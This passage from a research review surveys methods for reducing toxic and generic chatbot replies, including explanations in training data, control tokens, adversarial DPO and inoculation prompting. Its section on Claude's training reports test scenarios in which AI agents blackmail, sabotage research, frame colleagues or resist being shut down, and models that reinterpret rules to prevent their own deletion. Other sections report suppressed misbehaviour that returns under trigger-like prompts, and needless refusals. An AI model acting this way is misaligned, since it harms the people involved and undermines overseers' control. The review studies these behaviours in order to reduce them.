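The researchers also trained a separate model, Canary, to generate a safety label and any relevant rules for a conversation. They added its rules to the prompts of GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3 for 600 conversations that Canary had not classed as casual. Judges preferred replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. With Canary's rules, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall.

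However, the prompt also described the speaker as trying to explain the rule gently, which could improve a reply by itself. A further test helps separate this effect from that of the rule. Judges preferred GPT-3's replies with Canary's rules in 55.7% of comparisons and its replies with random or irrelevant rules in 28.4%. The content of the rule therefore matters, although an irrelevant rule can also push a reply off topic, which exaggerates the benefit of a relevant one.

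These experiments changed the prompt but not the models' training. They show that a model can write a better reply when it is given a good rule, but following a given rule is easier than learning to produce good ones.

### Explanations and generic replies

The most direct evidence on generic replies comes from a different kind of explanation, which states the common knowledge linking a message to its reply. If someone says they need flowers for their wife, a chatbot might first write "rose is a type of flower" and then suggest red roses. A generic reply needs no such link, so writing one down might steer the model towards a more specific reply.

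Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested this on DialoGPT in *Think Before You Speak* (2021). They took exchanges from four dialogue corpora and searched ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, for a fact connecting a word in the message to a word in the reply. They found one for about a third of the exchanges. They then trained DialoGPT to write the fact, phrased as a question and answer, before the reply.

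Judges used 300 test conversations to compare this model with a DialoGPT fine-tuned on all 159,000 exchanges without the facts. They rated the replies written after a fact as significantly more specific, more informative and more in line with common sense. The two models' replies were about equal on grammar, coherence and how engaging they were. In one conversation, a speaker said they were moving to another state for a new job. The model trained without facts produced the reply "I am not sure where I want to live." The other model produced the fact that pay is related to jobs, followed by a question about whether the new employer would pay a lot.

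The added fact can also lead to a specific but absurd reply. When one speaker described grabbing a gun after seeing something move in the woods, the model generated the fact "move is related to change" and replied, "Did you change your mind?" But judges found that about 85% of the facts made sense and a similar share were relevant. When Zhou and colleagues instead gave the model facts from unrelated conversations, its replies got significantly worse on four of the six qualities.

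The gain in specificity may also come from how the training data was selected. Zhou and colleagues could find a connecting fact only when the message and reply were about related things, so their method also filtered for coherence. Xu and colleagues had found that a coherence filter alone made replies far more varied. Training a model on the same exchanges without the facts would have separated the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues did not report doing so.

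Later researchers used longer explanations. In *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents*, Chae, Song and colleagues (2023) built DOCTOR, a separate model that reasons about what a conversation leaves unsaid and passes its reasoning to a chatbot. They report that this significantly improved the chatbot's replies. *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) compared DOCTOR with a system that differed mainly in where its commonsense inferences came from. Judges strongly preferred the newer system, so the quality of the explanations can matter as much as whether they are included.

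### Explaining harmful text during pre-training

ProsocialDialog attaches a reason to individual replies. Maini and colleagues put reasons into pre-training, mostly in texts that are not conversations. They made three kinds of text out of harmful web pages:

- **Rewritten pages** keep the facts but add context and warnings. A web page offering a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the racism behind it to a child. This collection has about 100 billion tokens, in formats that include podcasts and classroom lectures.
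- **Refusals with reasons** turn the most harmful pages into dialogues. One speaker makes a harmful request, and the other declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative.
- **Moral education texts** turn those dialogues into articles about the ethics of the behaviour.

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of data, then gave them all the same instruction and safety training. Every model then refused nearly all the harmful requests in standard tests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken earlier safety training, and tested them again to see how well the safety had lasted.

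| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Safest text, rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| All of these and moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe, while each kind of explanatory text made them safer. But each step added new material about harmful subjects as well as reasons. The refusals, for example, trained the model to decline requests. Maini and colleagues did not train a version on the same refusals without the reasons, so the 8.5-point drop at that step could come mostly from the refusals themselves. The moral education texts are better evidence that explanations help because they are not replies, although they also covered the subjects of the refusals again.

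The benefit came without more needless refusals in a test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The experiment measured whether models answered harmful requests, not whether they insulted people or gave dull replies in ordinary conversation.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They pre-trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. They introduced the explanatory material immediately, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. With standard text generation, the newly pre-trained models were safest when the material was introduced after 20% or 60%, and least safe when it was never introduced. After the mathematics training, introducing it at about 20% gave the best result.

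*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* suggests that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can make good use of safety material. Models that start earlier also see more of that material, but those that saw the most were not always the safest, so quantity alone does not explain the results. General ability hardly changed, with an average score on seven benchmarks of 37.2% for an immediate start and 36.1% with no explanatory material. Every version with explanatory material included both rewritten pages and refusals, so the study does not show how much the stated reasons contributed.

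### Reasoning before a refusal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can add explanations to these models' fine-tuning data by including safety reasoning.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several ways of adding explanations to safety training data. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 100 harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote long reasoning for two versions of the data, one with its default instructions and one with instructions to identify the risk and refuse without hesitation. GPT-4o wrote short reasoning for a third version and a checklist of eight categories of harm for a fourth. The last version had no reasoning and gave the same one-sentence refusal to every harmful request.

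The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response, averaged over 50 harmful questions asked directly and in two disguised forms.

| Reasoning in the safety data | R1-Qwen 7B | R1-Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | R1-Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Long, default instructions | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Long, improved instructions | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
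| Short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Checklist | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| None, fixed refusal | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

On three of the four models, safety data with good reasoning worked far better than a fixed refusal. On Qwen3 14B, the fixed refusal produced the safest model, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Training on fixed refusals also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 92.2% to 52.2%. The scores may have fallen because the refusal examples taught the models to skip their reasoning on other tasks too.

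When Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning, they also replaced the varied refusals with one repeated sentence. Kim and Kim had already found that stock refusals affect how a model behaves even when it doesn't reason first. To measure the effect of reasoning alone, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to keep the varied refusals and delete only the reasoning.

The results are clearer about bad reasoning. In many of DeepSeek-R1's default responses, the model rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its disguise, such as whether to play the character the user had asked for. A safety filter did not catch this hesitation because the text contained nothing harmful, and the share of examples with it rose from 33% to 66% after filtering. Removing examples with other faults did not make the 7-billion-parameter model safer, but removing the hesitant ones as well reduced its unsafe responses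 to one type of attack from 45% to 21%. Training on hesitant explanations can therefore teach a model to hesitate, even when the replies they lead to are safe.

The safer models also refused more harmless requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, needless refusals rose from 0.8% to 6.7% with improved long reasoning and to 12.0% with short reasoning. Without the 100 harmless examples in the training data, the rate rose to as high as 54.7%.

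### Reasons in Claude's training

Anthropic has tested explanations against a different fault in a larger commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. In fictional test scenarios, Claude could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. The results measure misconduct in these tests, so they are not direct evidence about toxic or generic replies.

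The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well. This only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses also avoided misconduct, but more of them discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

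Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says the responses were rewritten to include deliberation about values. The comparison was less controlled than this suggests, because the two sets contained newly generated responses, which could differ in tone, length or choice of action as well as in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

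Claude also improved after training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the agent scenarios. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Misconduct was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. The first drafts already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so the revision must have added something important. It could have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it.

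The fourth kind of rationale, which appears in separate text rather than with a reply, also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Many of the stories explain the characters' decisions. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

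Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program developed a similar method called model spec midtraining. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the method trains a model on machine-written memos, reports and blog posts about its intended values, after pre-training and before training on examples of good behaviour. In tests where an agent faced being shut down, average misconduct fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. With Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its safety rules, the rates were 14% and 48%, respectively.

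Li and colleagues also found that documents explaining the values behind rules worked better in new situations than documents that only listed the rules. Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify misconduct, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rules required them to prevent. Specific guidance also worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human. According to The Decoder, the researchers did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

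### Do the reasons themselves help?

Adding an explanation usually changes other things too. The text gets longer, the reply may improve, or a more capable model may have written the text. The table shows how well each comparison separates the effect of the explanation from the effects of these other changes.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed besides the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Prost, with and without rules | Starting model, conversations and replies | Length of the training text |
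| DialoGPT, with and without connecting facts | Starting model and source corpora | Choice and number of exchanges |
| Safety Pretraining, one addition at a time | Model size and later training | Subject, format and author of the text |
| Reasoning models, with and without reasoning | Starting model and number of examples | Wording of the refusals |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with and without ethical reasoning | Starting model, type of scenario and, in a partial repeat, number of transcripts | The rest of each response |

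Length is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning on most models, and the default long reasoning was much worse than either. The longer text often covered extra possibilities, such as whether the user was just curious, but these rarely changed the decision to refuse.

Better replies are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Prost's comparison is the only one of these in which the replies were identical, and judges found only a small improvement. The gains were much larger for Claude and most of the reasoning models, where the replies changed too. This pattern would be expected if better replies accounted for part of the larger gains, but it is only suggestive because the experiments tested different faults in very different models.

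Results also depend on which model writes the explanations. Zhang and colleagues had other models write the safety data for their 7-billion-parameter model. With short reasoning, unsafe responses averaged 7.3% when GPT-4o wrote the data and 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. With improved long reasoning, they averaged 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Default long reasoning did much worse, averaging 38.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.0% for Gemini, so the kind of reasoning mattered more than which model wrote it. In Safety Pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanatory texts for 1.7-billion-parameter models, which may have benefited from learning from a more capable model.

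Li and colleagues' work on midtraining is the most direct test of the effect of the reasons themselves. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first copy favoured pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

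The copies had learned the same behaviour, so neither better nor more examples can explain why they diverged. Li and colleagues also found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a result of the value, not just mention the two together. A stated reason can therefore change what a model learns from an example. But a model can learn a bad reason as easily as a good one. For example, a chatbot that learns to avoid insults because they provoke complaints might still agree with an insult that nobody is likely to complain about.

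## Labelling toxic examples instead of removing them

A developer can also leave a toxic reply in the corpus and mark it as toxic, as Xu and colleagues did with BlenderBot's control tokens. The aim is to train a model that produces insults only when the mark is present, so the developer can omit the mark when the model is in use. The mark is a label rather than a rationale because it doesn't include a reason. A rationale for marking a joke about immigrants as toxic might be "this joke treats immigrants as criminals."

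Labelling keeps text that a filter would discard, which could be useful if toxic text makes later safety training more effective, as the experiments with 4chan data suggested. But it also makes the model's behaviour depend on the label. Suppose 10% of the recorded replies to a message $x$ are toxic. The probability of any reply $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = 0.1\,p(y \mid x, \text{toxic}) + 0.9\,p(y \mid x, \text{safe})$$

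A developer who always supplies the "safe" label samples only from $p(y \mid x, \text{safe})$, which gives insults little probability if the labels are accurate. Without a label, the model can also draw on what it learned from the examples labelled toxic, and up to 10% of its replies may be toxic again.

### Control tokens in pre-training

Control tokens had only modest effects on DialoGPT and the full-sized BlenderBot. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had more success by adding them during pre-training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They took 3.32 billion tokens of text from the Pile, scored each sentence with Detoxify, put a token meaning "good" or "bad" before it, and trained models with 124 million parameters on the labelled text. Text generated after a "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained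 without labels.

They also tried filtering and several changes to the loss, such as directly lowering the probability of toxic sentences. Of these methods, control tokens produced the least toxic text and kept the model's predictions closest to GPT-3's, which roughly indicates that it kept its general ability. Labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents. Adding the labels only in later fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less, even with 1.6 billion tokens, which may be why the chatbots had gained so little.

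The models were tiny, though, and Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output, so any kind of insult it misses would have gone undetected in both.

### Scores and instructions before the text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used human-readable labels. They split their pre-training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. In one version of the corpus, they wrote "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before harmless ones. In another, they used short instructions or descriptions, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

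For the instruction version, the researchers labelled 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5 and 90% of those that scored below 0.1. About 65% of the corpus had no label, and most of that text scored in between. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a filtered corpus, in which they replaced the toxic samples with harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same.

The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of a model's 25 continuations was toxic. Each model was trained on 150 million samples.

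| Parameters | Unchanged corpus | Filtered corpus | Instructions, no label in use | Instructions, "non-toxic" label in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

With the "non-toxic" label, toxic output fell by 60% to 70% at every model size, far more than with filtering. Numerical scores worked nearly as well on the two smaller models, where toxic output was 17% and 16%. Without a label, the instructions reduced toxic output less than filtering did, although only about 0.6% of the unlabelled samples were toxic, compared with 4.1% of the whole corpus. Some of what the models learned from labelled toxic text therefore seems to have carried over to use without a label.

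The filter in this comparison was mild. In a test on the smallest model with less training text, a stricter cut-off of 0.35 lowered the toxic share from 36% to 23%, closer to the 15% achieved with the instruction label.

Prabhumoye and colleagues expected filtering to damage a model's ability to recognise offensive text and labels to protect it, but their results don't settle the question. On four detection tasks, where guessing scores 50, the two smaller models averaged between about 50 and 57. The 8.3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7 to 61.7 with instructions, but also to 61.0 with filtering.

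The labels also include the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly marks African-American English as toxic, asking the model for "non-toxic" text can steer it away from that dialect, much as filtering would. Anyone who can edit the model's input can also request toxic text by using the "toxic" label instead.

### Adversarial DPO

That last weakness can be useful during training, because a model that produces toxic replies on request can generate its own bad examples. In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary conversations and on 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had provoked a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They marked the unsafe conversations with a "toxic" control token.

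The model then wrote two ordinary replies to each of a new set of messages and, with the token added, a toxic one. A larger, safety-trained Llama 2 chose the better of the two ordinary replies. Ordinary DPO would train the model to favour the chosen reply $w$ over the rejected reply $l$. Adversarial DPO adds a comparison with the toxic reply $t$, so that training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right] + \gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\text{tox}}(t)}\right]\right)$$

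All the probabilities depend on the message, which the formula leaves out for brevity. As in Optimus, $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy. The new term $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ is the same frozen copy with the "toxic" token in its input. The second bracket grows as the chatbot becomes less likely to write $t$ relative to $\pi_{\text{tox}}$. Kim and Lee set $\beta$ to 0.3 and $\gamma$ to 0.2.

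GPT-4 judged the replies to 772 provocations and to friendly conversations from Blended Skill Talk.

| Training | Coherent, provoked | Evasive, provoked | Toxic, provoked | Coherent, friendly | Evasive, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no toxic data | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning, labelled toxic data | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| DPO, no toxic data | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% |
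| DPO, labelled toxic data | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

Labelling was not enough by itself. Adding the labelled toxic data nearly tripled the rate of toxic replies under provocation, from 4.7% to 13.3%.

Ordinary DPO removed almost all the toxicity but made the chatbot much blander. More than half of its replies to provocations were evasive, often "I don't know" or "I don't understand", and it became evasive in friendly conversation too. Kim and Lee suggest that evasion is a safe compromise when the preferred replies reflect many different values, and that a clearly toxic example gives the model something definite to avoid.

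Adversarial DPO left a few more toxic replies, about nine in 772, but hardly increased evasion. Part of its advantage over ordinary DPO came from the starting model. Ordinary DPO gave evasive replies to 23.7% of friendly messages when it started from the cleaner model, but to 10.9% when it started from the same model as adversarial DPO. Adversarial DPO's rate was 2.7%, and the adversarial comparison presumably accounts for most of that further fall. Kim and Lee trained each model only once, and GPT-4's judgements matched people's only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.776 on a sample of 300 replies.

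### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers who use control tokens must sort the toxic examples from the harmless ones. Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in October 2025, avoids this step. The developer adds the same instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour before every training example, then leaves it out after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both traits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

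Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. If the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 after an English question, the loss for that word is 4.6, so training changes the model a lot. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1 and the model has little left to learn. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more predictable, so the model still has to learn those.

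### The test on Change My View

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to toxic chat data from Reddit's Change My View forum, where people post an opinion and others try to argue them out of it. The researchers wanted a model to learn to persuade without being abusive.

The researchers collected about 24,000 posts with replies that were both persuasive and toxic, chosen to make the effect easier to see. A Claude Sonnet model rated persuasiveness from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's Moderation service scored harassment from 0 to 1. The training replies averaged 5.82 for persuasiveness and 0.362 for harassment. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen-2-7B, which had not been trained as an assistant, to write the reply to each post.

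Each inoculated model trained with one of five requests:

- a mean and disrespectful reply
- a very mean and disrespectful reply
- a very mean and disrespectful reply with profanity
- a harassing reply
- a reply that would trigger a moderation API

The researchers trained the comparison model without such a request and asked it for a nice and respectful reply only when they tested it. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to lower harassment scores than the comparison model's. Requests for a "very mean" reply worked better than the milder request for a harassing one, and the request about the moderation API did not work. Unrelated instructions, such as to answer in English, reduced harassment less than the four successful prompts, so a change of wording between training and use doesn't explain the whole effect. The successful prompts also made replies slightly more persuasive, possibly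 because the judge found politer arguments more convincing.

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for why stronger wording helps. If $h$ is the harassment score, then

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + k\,(h_{\text{data}} - h_{\text{prompted}})$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the model's scores with an ordinary prompt, before and after training. $h_{\text{prompted}}$ is its score before training when the prompt asks for abuse, and $k$ is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts.

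In an invented example, the untrained model scores 0.02, the data scores 0.36 and $k$ is 0.8. If a mild request raises the untrained model's score to 0.16, training has to add 0.20, and the final score is 0.18. If a stronger request raises it to 0.31, training adds only 0.05, and the final score is 0.06. On the Reddit data, prompts that drew more harassment from the untrained model tended to give better protection, with a correlation of 0.69. The request about the moderation API may have failed because it was too indirect for the untrained model to act on.

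In the Reddit test, the inoculated model scored lower for harassment than the model trained without inoculation, even when asked for a mean reply. The two models complied with other harmful requests about equally often. In a separate coding experiment, however, one inoculated model became more likely to follow harmful instructions.

Early results also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. When Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation prompts to harmless Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions, so using the method as a precaution has a drawback. The test did not measure how often the model agreed with offensive posts or gave generic replies.

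### How suppressed behaviour returns

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. The paper's experiments, mostly on misconduct other than insults, show that a model can look safe in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Even prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger the misbehaviour. The effect was usually weaker when the model had written its own training replies or when the data included reasoning, but neither change reliably removed it.

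*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt produces internal activity in the model closer to that produced by the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe data with a newly learned token, but prompts that hinted at the token's meaning still increased misbehaviour.

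Wanted behaviour can disappear too. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, re-examined seven published experiments, including the one on Change My View. They argue that a model can tie everything it learns to a fixed training prompt, so that removing the prompt weakens good habits along with bad ones. In some of the experiments, even an irrelevant training prompt suppressed what the model had learned. Some of the reported benefit may therefore come from the change of prompt rather than the request for bad behaviour. Varying the prompt's wording during training often restored the wanted behaviour, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour.

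A more basic obstacle with toxic replies is that a safety-trained model may refuse the request for abuse, in which case the request doesn't make the abusive replies any less surprising. Riché, Tan and colleagues (*Inoculation Adapters*, 2026) found that inoculation prompting failed to suppress hate speech for this reason. They instead trained a small add-on to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached it while the model learned the main task, and then discarded it. This suppressed the hate speech, and the simplest version left fewer prompts that could bring unwanted behaviour back, but it tended to preserve less of the wanted behaviour.

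Suppressing bad replies also doesn't teach a model to give good ones. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false claims and found that inoculated models rarely gave the correct answer instead. A chatbot that no longer agrees with an insult might likewise give a neutral or evasive reply, though the experiment used mathematics problems, not offensive remarks.

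A small set of clean examples can make inoculation work better. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts only on examples that might contain the unwanted behaviour. They paired the clean examples, 5% of the data, with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. Across six experiments, none on toxic replies, this kept more of the wanted behaviour and let through less of the unwanted behaviour than standard inoculation did. Putting bad examples in the clean set by mistake did much more harm than leaving clean ones out, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples out of that set.

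## Whether the gains hold across models and sizes

Most experiments so far used one or two models, often of a single size. A developer who reads that a remedy worked on BlenderBot needs to know whether it would also work on a different model, on a larger one, or with more training data. The answers can differ, since a corpus might help every small model but not a large one, or help only models similar to the one that wrote its replies. Few researchers have varied all three, and fewer still measured both toxic and generic replies when they did.

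### A test of both faults on three models

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2023) came closest in *EXMODD*. Their corpus has 9,989 exchanges about photographs. Each contains a picture, a person's remark about it, a reply, and an explanation of the reply. The pictures and remarks match those in Image-Chat, a corpus about 20 times as large in which people also wrote the replies. In EXMODD, GPT-3.5 wrote the replies and explanations.

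GPT-3.5 couldn't take images as input, so the researchers used three vision programs to describe the scene, the objects in it and its regions. GPT-3.5 turned these descriptions into a paragraph. The researchers then gave it the paragraph and the remark, with instructions to reply in at most 16 words, explain the reply, and avoid generic responses such as "Why do you say that?" They estimate that the corpus cost about $14 to produce.

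The researchers fine-tuned three models that accept both images and text, training each on either the human replies or the GPT-3.5 replies to the same pictures and remarks. They repeated this with ten dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 9,989 exchanges, and tested the models on a separate set of Image-Chat remarks. They measured toxicity with Detoxify and variety with Distinct-n.

| Model | Parameters | Toxicity, human replies | Toxicity, GPT-3.5 replies | Data sizes at which GPT-3.5 replies gave higher Distinct-1 |
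|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIT | 176.6 million | 1.46 | 0.39 | 6 of 10 |
| ALBEF | 290 million | 1.69 | 0.11 | 9 of 10 |
| BLIP | 446.5 million | 1.43 | 0.09 | 8 of 10 |

Toxicity fell by 74% in GIT and by 94% in the other two models. The three models differ in design, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one of them. However, all the scores were low to begin with. The human replies in Image-Chat averaged 5.41, well above the score of any model trained on them.

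The gain in variety was less consistent. GIT's mixed Distinct-1 scores may reflect reply length more than variety. Its two versions wrote replies of different average lengths at nine of the ten data sizes, and the version with shorter replies scored higher at eight of those nine. Length can't explain BLIP's gains, because the version trained on GPT-3.5 replies wrote longer replies at all eight sizes where it scored higher.

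#### What happened with more data

More data did not steadily increase variety. When BLIP was trained on GPT-3.5 replies, its Distinct-1 score was 0.074 with 1,000 exchanges, 0.219 with 7,000, 0.081 with 9,000 and 0.172 with 9,989. Yin and colleagues tried other ways of combining the data but couldn't explain the drop. BLIP's score with human replies also fell at 9,000 exchanges, from 0.165 to 0.057, so the GPT-3.5 replies were probably not the cause. The paper gives only one result for each model, corpus and size. If scores can swing this much between neighbouring sizes, how often one corpus beats another is more informative than the margin in any single comparison.

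In all three models, training on all of Image-Chat, a much larger human-written corpus, gave more varied wording than training on the 9,989 GPT-3.5 replies. In GIT, for example, Distinct-1, which measures this variety, was 0.241 with Image-Chat and 0.182 with the GPT-3.5 replies. Training on the GPT-3.5 replies gave higher coherence, which measures how similar a reply is to the message. The coherence scores in GIT were 0.760 with the GPT-3.5 replies and 0.728 with Image-Chat, and the gap was wider in the other two models.

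The researchers also replaced between 1,000 and 9,989 replies in the full Image-Chat training set with replies from GPT-3.5. Distinct-1 rose in all ten runs for ALBEF and all ten for BLIP, but fell in seven of ten for GIT.

Ten gains out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared all ten runs of a model with the same single run on unmodified data. If that run happened to score low, every other run would look like an improvement. BLIP's gain rose from 0.007 with 7,000 replies replaced to 0.036 with 8,000, a large jump for a change to about 0.5% of the corpus.

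#### Limits of the design

Yin and colleagues trained models to write EXMODD's explanations as a separate task, so the reply models didn't learn from them. GPT-3.5 also wrote each explanation after the reply, so the explanation could not have been reasoning that led to the reply. The researchers argue that understanding and reply quality go together, because BLIP was best at writing explanations and GIT was worst, which matches the models' other results. Three models are too few to establish this link. The experiment tests replacement, and it provides little evidence about whether explanations help.

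The paper reports one toxicity score per model and corpus, so we can't tell whether 1,000 clean replies would have worked as well as 9,989. It also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. GIT was the smallest model and improved the least, but it also had a different design from the others.

EXMODD's Distinct-1 was 9.43%, against 5.69% for Image-Chat and 2.05% for DailyDialog, but EXMODD has the fewest dialogues of the three, which tends to raise the score. Comparing the trained models is more reliable because both versions were trained on the same number of exchanges.

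Detoxify also scored each reply without its context, so it would have missed polite agreement with a cruel remark.

### Larger models

#### LaMDA at three sizes

At Google, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) ran the widest test of model size that covers both toxic and generic replies. In *LaMDA*, they pre-trained chatbots with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words, about half of them from conversations on public forums.

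Crowdworkers then held about 14,000 conversations with the model, some of them meant to provoke it. Other workers rated the replies for sense, specificity, interest and safety, and the researchers trained the model to predict these ratings. They used the predictions in two ways. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data and kept the best 800,000 for fine-tuning. When the chatbot was in use, it also wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety score, and chose the one with the highest value of

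$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

In an invented example, "I don't know" might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, for a weighted total of 2.77. A detailed answer with probabilities of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.3 would total 3.75 and be chosen, even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

The table gives the share of replies that workers judged safe and the share they judged specific, before and after all the later training.

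| Parameters | Safe, before | Safe, after | Specific, before | Specific, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 46.5% | 74.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 46.5% | 77.4% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 49.8% | 79.0% |

Making the model nearly 70 times larger, with no other change, raised safety and specificity by only about three percentage points each. Further training raised the smallest model's safety by 9 percentage points and its specificity by 28. It cut unsafe replies by 59%, 48% and 60% at the three sizes, with no clear trend as the model got larger.

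This is good evidence that one method can reduce both faults at very different sizes, but better data was only part of the method. The pre-trained versions chose among 16 candidate replies by probability and length, while the fine-tuned versions favoured sensible, specific ones, so some of the gain in specificity must come from how replies were chosen. The finished chatbots could also search for information, but this seems to have mattered little, because the 137-billion-parameter version already reached 94.6% for safety and 77.1% for specificity before the researchers taught it to search. They didn't test filtered fine-tuning data without also checking the chatbot's output.

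#### Larger chatbots without a remedy

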